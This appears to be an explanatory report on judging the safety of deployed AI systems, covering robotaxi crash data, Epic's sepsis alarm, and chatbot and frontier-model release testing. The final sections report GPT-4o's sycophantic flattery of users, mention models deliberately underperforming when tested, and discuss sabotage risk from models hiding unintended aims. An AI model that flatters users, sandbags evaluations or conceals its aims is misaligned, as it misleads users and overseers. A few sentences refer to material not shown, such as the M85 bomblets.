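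Unreported crashes are another source of error. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, and raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities, but the adjustment can't account for most of the result. The other two outcomes in the table have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

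A driverless car also has fewer people in it to hurt, because it has no driver and often no passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty seats are unlikely to be the main explanation for the fall in injury crashes.

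The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. Researchers can use insurance claims to account for the age of the car. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive, but it would be more relevant to a city that wants to know whether a robotaxi is safer than a careful taxi driver.

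Critics can also underrate the safety of robotaxis by comparing them with the wrong crash rate for human drivers. In 2022, police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles. Robotaxi figures count a vehicle each time it is in a crash, so they should be compared with the second rate. Using the first would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

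The comparison's biggest limits concern where the cars drive. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), and a benchmark for city streets could not have revealed that fault. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the service was running in 15 American cities by late October. The published crash record covers only five areas, none with much snow, and combines results from many versions of the software. The record is still impressive for those five areas, but it is much weaker evidence for a regulator in a snowy city.

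### The stopped school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such cases, and Atlanta's schools another six. In one of the Austin cases the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

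Waymo recalled the software in December. Its report to NHTSA covers 3,067 driving systems running releases from 20 August until the release of 5 November 2025, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers the children on one route, but a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet.

Waymo said all the cars had the corrected software by mid-November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after mid-November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That suggests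 later changes helped, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it.

These cases need not appear in a crash rate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 25 violations carried a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a child. The expected harm would be a quarter of one injury crash, which would be too small to detect among Waymo's 183, although few parents would accept a 1 in 100 chance each time.

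Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for this fault, because robotaxis drive at night, at weekends and during school holidays, when there are no school buses to pass. The useful rate would be violations per stopped school bus encountered, compared with the same rate for human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Without both rates, nobody can say whether Waymo was worse than people at this task. The failure is still informative. A television station caught it, but a safety case ought to have caught it first, because stopping for a school bus is a basic and foreseeable duty.

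### What Cruise left out

In September 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over its first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for an impact on the side of the car, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and injured her severely.

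A rule to pull over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But here the rule was safe only if the software correctly identified what the car had hit. A person at the wheel would very probably have realised that the pedestrian was under the car, or at least got out to look. In crash statistics, the episode counts as one serious-injury crash started by a human driver, with no record that the driverless car dragged the pedestrian.

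Regulators nearly missed the dragging as well. Cruise staff met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it, and that a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

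On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The regulator based the suspension on one event and on what Cruise had concealed about it, not on the company's crash rate. A crash rate would have been hard to use. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 but had no mileage figures from which to calculate a rate. The regulator's decision was reasonable because it depended on Cruise for almost everything it knew about the cars, and an omission from one report cast doubt on the others.

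### Tesla and the attentive driver

Most Teslas on the road still need a driver. Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and take over when needed. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, while a Waymo, which needs no human supervision within its service area, is Level 4. Tesla's argument for safe use is that an attentive driver will correct the system's mistakes.

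This is the premise about users again, and there is good reason to doubt it. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous, that attention fades and that many drivers trust the technology too much. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which lasted almost three years and closed in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to add stronger reminders to pay attention. Cars that had received the reminders were still crashing, so NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry to find out whether the reminders worked.

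NHTSA later opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving. The first began in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The second began a year later and covered nearly 2.9 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. In these cases both the system and the supervising driver may have failed, and Tesla can point out that its instructions make the driver responsible. In August 2025 a Miami jury accepted only part of that defence, finding Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 death that occurred while a driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone.

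Tesla's main evidence is its crash rate. In its quarterly safety reports it has claimed roughly one crash for every six or seven million miles with Autopilot on, against a national average of about one every 700,000. But Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another restraint, such as a seat belt tensioner, went off, while the national average was based on police reports. NHTSA found that an airbag goes off in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If Tesla had counted only airbag crashes, this mismatch by itself would make an average car look more than five times as safe as it is.

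People use Autopilot mainly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages, Autopilot no longer appeared safer than driving the same cars by hand. In late 2025 Tesla began to separate major collisions from minor ones and highways from other roads. That is an improvement, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on.

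Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers learn of crashes only when a customer complains. Critics therefore can't show that Tesla's system is worse than a rival's just by counting reported crashes.

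A record of supervised driving is very weak evidence of how safely the same car would drive without supervision. If a car with a human supervisor crashes once in five million miles, and the supervisor catches 99 of every 100 mistakes that would otherwise cause a crash, the car alone would crash about once in 50,000 miles. This estimate depends heavily on the share of mistakes the supervisor catches, which can't be worked out from the crash rate of car and supervisor together.

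Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. The first rides without an employee in the car took place in January 2026. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of the robotaxis' crashes confidential, so outsiders often can't tell whether the Tesla hit something or was hit. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage and that other companies do not. Until Tesla does, outsiders can find examples of failure in its robotaxi record but can't verify a driverless crash rate.

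### The federal crash-reporting order

Nearly all the American figures above depend on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency issued in 2021 and last substantially changed in June 2025. It requires the car makers, software developers and fleet operators it names to report certain crashes on public roads. A crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out crashes in which the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, at the last moment.

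For both driverless and Level 2 systems, the company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills somebody, sends a person to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Companies with driverless systems must also report lesser crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Minor Level 2 crashes go unreported. Before the 2025 change, driverless cars had no such minimum, so even slight damage was reported. IIHS gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than better driving.

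NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed a fault. They also have trouble telling a car that stopped too suddenly from one that another driver hit at a red light if the written account is missing. Waymo publishes a list that links its crashes to the federal reports, which makes its figures much easier to check.

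The order doesn't require companies to report miles, so its data alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. Dividing the crashes by a company's total mileage might not give a fair rate either, because a safety driver may have been at the wheel for some of those miles. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened under human supervision. Including those 25 in a driverless rate would have raised it by almost 40 percent.

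Crash reports can be useful even without data on miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, using reports from every company that files them. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their total, and the study's results agree with Waymo's on this. But the mix doesn't measure the overall level of danger, because a company that doubled its rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as before.

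The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash, which is why the school bus cases reached NHTSA through a television station and a school district. NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and a single well-described crash can be enough for that. Comparing fleets, or following one fleet as it grows, requires regular mileage figures that separate driverless from supervised driving. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, and the order doesn't require it to keep publishing its mileage.

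## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse than its maker reported

A hospital alarm's failure can be harder to notice than a car crash, because if the alarm stays silent, staff see only a patient getting sicker. The alarms in this case are meant to detect sepsis, a severe immune response to infection that can damage the organs. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and about 270,000 of them die. Prompt treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in other illnesses.

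### How the alarm scores a patient

Epic Systems, one of the largest American makers of electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's successor.

The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, including orders for antibiotics. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) explains that Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight,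 and that the University of Michigan's hospital chose six. One user of the system told MedCity News (2021) that warnings seemed to appear two or three times a day and left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

A hypothetical ward with six patients shows how researchers grade such an alarm. Two patients will develop sepsis, and their scores are 9 and 4. The other four have scores of 7, 5, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 6, the alarm flags the patients who scored 9 and 7. It catches one of the two sepsis cases, which is a sensitivity of 50 percent, and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches both cases but adds a second false alarm.

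The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank patients, whatever the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who set off the alarm, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. The ward has eight such pairs. The sepsis patient who scored 9 outranks all four patients without sepsis, and the one who scored 4 outranks two of them, so the area is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

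### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The company had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared past patients' scores at their own hospital with what later happened to the patients. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63.

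At a threshold of six, the model raised alerts on 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in about 7 percent of hospitalisations, so a patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have it as the average patient.

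Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses some false alarms. It also said that a hospital has to tune the model before using it, and that the study had not taken this into account. It pointed out that in the study's data the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

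The threshold doesn't explain much. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan used it for alerts. The model already missed two thirds of the cases at that threshold, and a higher one would have cut false alarms but missed even more cases. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is harder to dismiss, but if a model needs local tuning to work well, a hospital can learn little about what to expect from the maker's general figures.

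The 183 patients count in Epic's favour. They made up about 7 percent of the sepsis cases. The model raised alerts in roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients. The alerts may be a good use of nurses' time if checking a patient takes two minutes, but less so if staff have begun to ignore them.

### Why the two figures differed

Epic and the Michigan researchers had counted different things as sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals, and dated the illness from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal health agencies use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Nothing physical explains the gap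 between the two results, whereas spin and soft ground may have made the M85 fail more often in Lebanon.

The patients differed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a later comparison of hospitals, the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. A large university hospital tends to have many such patients.

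The most serious problem was that some of the model's inputs came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotic order goes into the record and raises the model's score. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis two hours later, a researcher looking back at the records will count the score as a successful early warning, even though the doctor had already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

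They measured its effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The researchers then graded the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
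|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same software on the same patients looks excellent in the first row and useless in the last. About 4.9 percent of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert in the last row gave staff almost no information about whether a patient had it.

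That row may understate the Epic model's performance. Doctors order antibiotics and blood tests for many reasons, so the researchers will have thrown out some scores from before anyone thought of sepsis. A model also has less information about a patient early on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no doctors' orders, and its area under the curve also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so leakage probably accounts for only part of that drop. Even so, neither model could pick out patients before their doctors did, which is what hospitals buy an early warning system to do.

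The choice of scores also helps explain why outside studies of the first version disagree so widely. Their results range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions found strong performance when they counted every score during a stay. The two Michigan studies used overlapping records from one hospital, so neither independently confirms the other. But Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments, and Wong and colleagues list that study among several that found it performed poorly.

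### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before, and Epic can adjust it to a hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of the cases:

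| Health system | Area under the curve | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the outside results broadly matched the maker's. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored only 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign.

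Most alerts were still false. A hospital that responded to every alert would handle 21 to 35 for each patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who had met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan that was 30 percent of the cases, and the model caught 60 percent of the rest, or about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there. Doctors may recognise many of the excluded patients quickly without help, but a buyer who reads only "60 percent sensitivity" will overestimate how many cases the model catches.

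An alarm in use can also change the data researchers grade it on. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. They did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

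In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The 2021 figures don't describe Epic's current product, but they remain relevant to hospitals that still use the old version.

### Who had to check

Epic tested both versions itself. Hospitals chose the thresholds and saw the results, but Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. University researchers with access to their hospital's records did that testing instead. Their first major study appeared three years after the model's release. The second version was on the market for more than three years before anyone outside Epic published a test of it at several health systems.

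The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to show that many medical devices are safe and effective before selling them. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors. To qualify, the software must let a professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption rests on a safe-use argument whose main premise is that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes.

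The agency doubts that premise for emergencies. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is a device, because the alarm gives a specific diagnosis or directive and staff who have to act fast are unlikely to have time to review its basis. It adds that time pressure makes people rely too heavily on automated suggestions. By the same logic, software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device, while the agency may choose not to regulate software that makes a similar long-range prediction.

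For years practice did not follow this view. In early 2024 hospitals across the country were using sepsis software, although none of the products on sale had FDA clearance. There was no public record of the agency acting against a hospital for using one. Prenosis obtained FDA authorisation for its sepsis software on 2 April 2024. Its chief executive, Bobby Reddy Jr., complained to MedTech Dive that some companies were breaking the rules by marketing AI products without authorisation, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

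A second company, Bayesian Health, obtained clearance in April 2026 for a device that it says detects sepsis before doctors suspect it. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the filing, describes a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 79.4 percent of the sepsis cases and left 89.5 percent of the other patients unflagged. The summary lists a target of more than 80 percent for the lower end of each figure's 95 percent confidence interval. For sepsis cases the lower end was 74.2 percent, so if the summary is right, the agency cleared a device that had missed one of its targets.

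Clearance doesn't end false alarms either. If 30 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, a device with those rates would flag about 24 of them and about 102 others, so roughly four flags in five would be wrong. But the maker had to produce the evidence before selling the product as a cleared device. Epic faced no such requirement when it sold its first version to hospitals.

### Why a missed case seldom becomes a device report

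In its clearance letter, the FDA reminded Bayesian Health that it must report adverse events. Under the agency's rules, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The system works best for visible failures, such as an infusion pump that stops or an implant that cracks.

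When an alarm stays silent, someone first has to realise that it should have sounded. The death may not make anyone suspect the alarm, because the patient was already ill and the record gives sepsis as the cause. No part has broken, since the software calculated the septic patient's score of 4 as its makers designed. Even a doctor who suspects the model can't tell from one case whether it is poor or has missed one of the cases that any alarm will miss. In the 2021 study, the model missed about 1,700 cases in less than a year at one hospital. The researchers found them by comparing every patient's score with their outcome, rather than waiting for complaints.

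False alarms are also unlikely to reach the agency. Each one takes a nurse a few minutes, and the harm comes when thousands of them lead staff to stop paying attention or to give antibiotics to people who don't need them. Recalls have a similar weakness, because somebody has to identify a defect before a company can correct it. And a company that believes its software is exempt, and therefore not a device, has no reason to file device reports.

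The FDA has acknowledged part of the problem. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can drift when the patients, equipment or treatment guidelines change. The agency asked hospitals and companies what they measure, where the data come from and what drop in performance triggers a closer look. It said the request did not propose a policy change.

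### A trial under working conditions

Hospitals can run a randomised trial instead of relying on a maker's test on old records or on years of unmonitored use. A trial tests the product on real patients under working conditions while its use is still limited. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to radiologists who used AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it.

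*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news service ecancer (2026).

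The design avoids several of the problems in the sepsis studies. Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike, so a difference in patients can't explain the result. The trial tested the radiologists and the software together, as a clinic would use them, so it covered human mistakes too. To count misses, the researchers waited to see which women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, and included those cancers when they calculated the share that screening had found. A cancer that the software overlooked would normally be found this way, whereas a sepsis alarm's misses stay hidden unless somebody goes through the records.

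Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial's evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers is therefore stronger than its evidence that AI keeps dangerous ones from being missed. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The result also comes from one country's screening programme, so a clinic with different patients, scanners or software would still have to check its own results.

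## Chatbots and frontier models: release tests, user harm and dangers without a record

A chatbot company can run a trial much more cheaply than a hospital. It gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares them with the rest, who keep the old one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did this before updating its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their mistakes.

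That fault showed up in use, and OpenAI could reverse the release. The worst harms people fear from the strongest models include helping someone make a biological weapon and working against the people who are supposed to control them. A regulator can't count on those dangers showing up in use or on being able to reverse the release, so decisions about them have to rest mostly on argument.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

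Engineers refine a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the model towards those that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

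Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. In the trial, users' ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use all seemed favourable. But some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

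OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease should hold back an update with good results. It released the update because the trial users liked the model, and later described this as the wrong call. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the "biggest miss" was giving the automated tests and the trial more weight than the testers' judgment, though that is easier to see afterwards. Testers may feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often this happens. As with the sepsis alarm, the value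 of a tester's unease depends on how often it is a false alarm.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

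### Why the trial gave the wrong answer

The trial involved real users with real questions, so it avoided the usual weakness of laboratory tests. But it relied on users' ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a sycophantic model can be expected to score well. The same kind of rating had also helped to train the model. A bigger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without revealing its sycophancy.

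OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who is delighted to hear that they should quit their job may feel differently a month later. A trial can detect this change only if it lasts long enough and the testers ask users again.

The size of a trial also matters when harms are serious but rare. If a company tried a model on 10,000 people, checked on all of them and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, by the calculation that gave 299 bomblets. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, that would be 150,000 people. OpenAI does not give the size of its trial, and thumbs-up counts would not have recorded such harm.

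Real use exposed the fault in about three days, after every test had missed it. But OpenAI does not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on bad advice in that time. The flattery was also blatant, and a model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when trial results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Under the old practice, a tester's concerns in effect had to outweigh good results to stop a release. The new policy puts more of the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, although OpenAI itself decides whether they have met it. The company added that people were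 using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change its tests had not kept up with.

### Long conversations and the lawsuits

Many chatbot tests consist of one question or a short exchange, but a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for weeks. In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. A model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figure for the size of this gap between testing and use.

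That same month Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed the model's release. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had bypassed its safeguards, violating the terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against the company were filed in California that month, some over other deaths. The families' complaints and OpenAI's answer are the parties' claims, not court findings.

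Lawsuits can add to the record, because a court can order a company to hand over whole conversations and internal documents about a release. A single full conversation may show how a safeguard failed, but a handful of cases can't show how often safeguards fail. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, and the chatbot may have helped others. To learn whether a model helps or harms users overall, researchers would have to compare what happens to similar people who use different versions of it or don't use it at all.

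### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The simplest safety case for such a model is that it cannot do the harm in question. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model, say for a serious cyberattack, and breaks the attack into tasks. It then tests the model on harmless stand-ins for those tasks. If the model fails at a task every attacker would need to do, the developer concludes that the model would be little help to them.

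The conclusion can be wrong even if the test results are accurate. An attacker may use a method that nobody described, or the stand-in tasks may be harder than the real ones. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure can have several explanations. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the testers have put more effort into getting it to succeed.

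Safety cases therefore depend heavily on the argument that links the tests to real attackers, and some leave it out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published example in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

### When the model has the ability

OpenAI could no longer make this argument about cyberattacks after September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the case for releasing it had to depend on safeguards.

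A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse and limit who gets access. Safety cases usually combine several of these layers because none is perfect. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if the same attacks get past all three, one in ten succeeds. The M85 had this weakness because its main fuze and its backup shared a detonator. AI safeguards may also share weaknesses, for instance when a filter runs on a model similar to the one it checks.

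Attackers can also try again. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So a reviewer needs to know how well the layers work together against a determined attacker, and how quickly the developer would notice and block them.

### Anthropic's claim of low risk and METR's review

Besides being misused, a model may be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the worst case, it might hide those aims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed this danger for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

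By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

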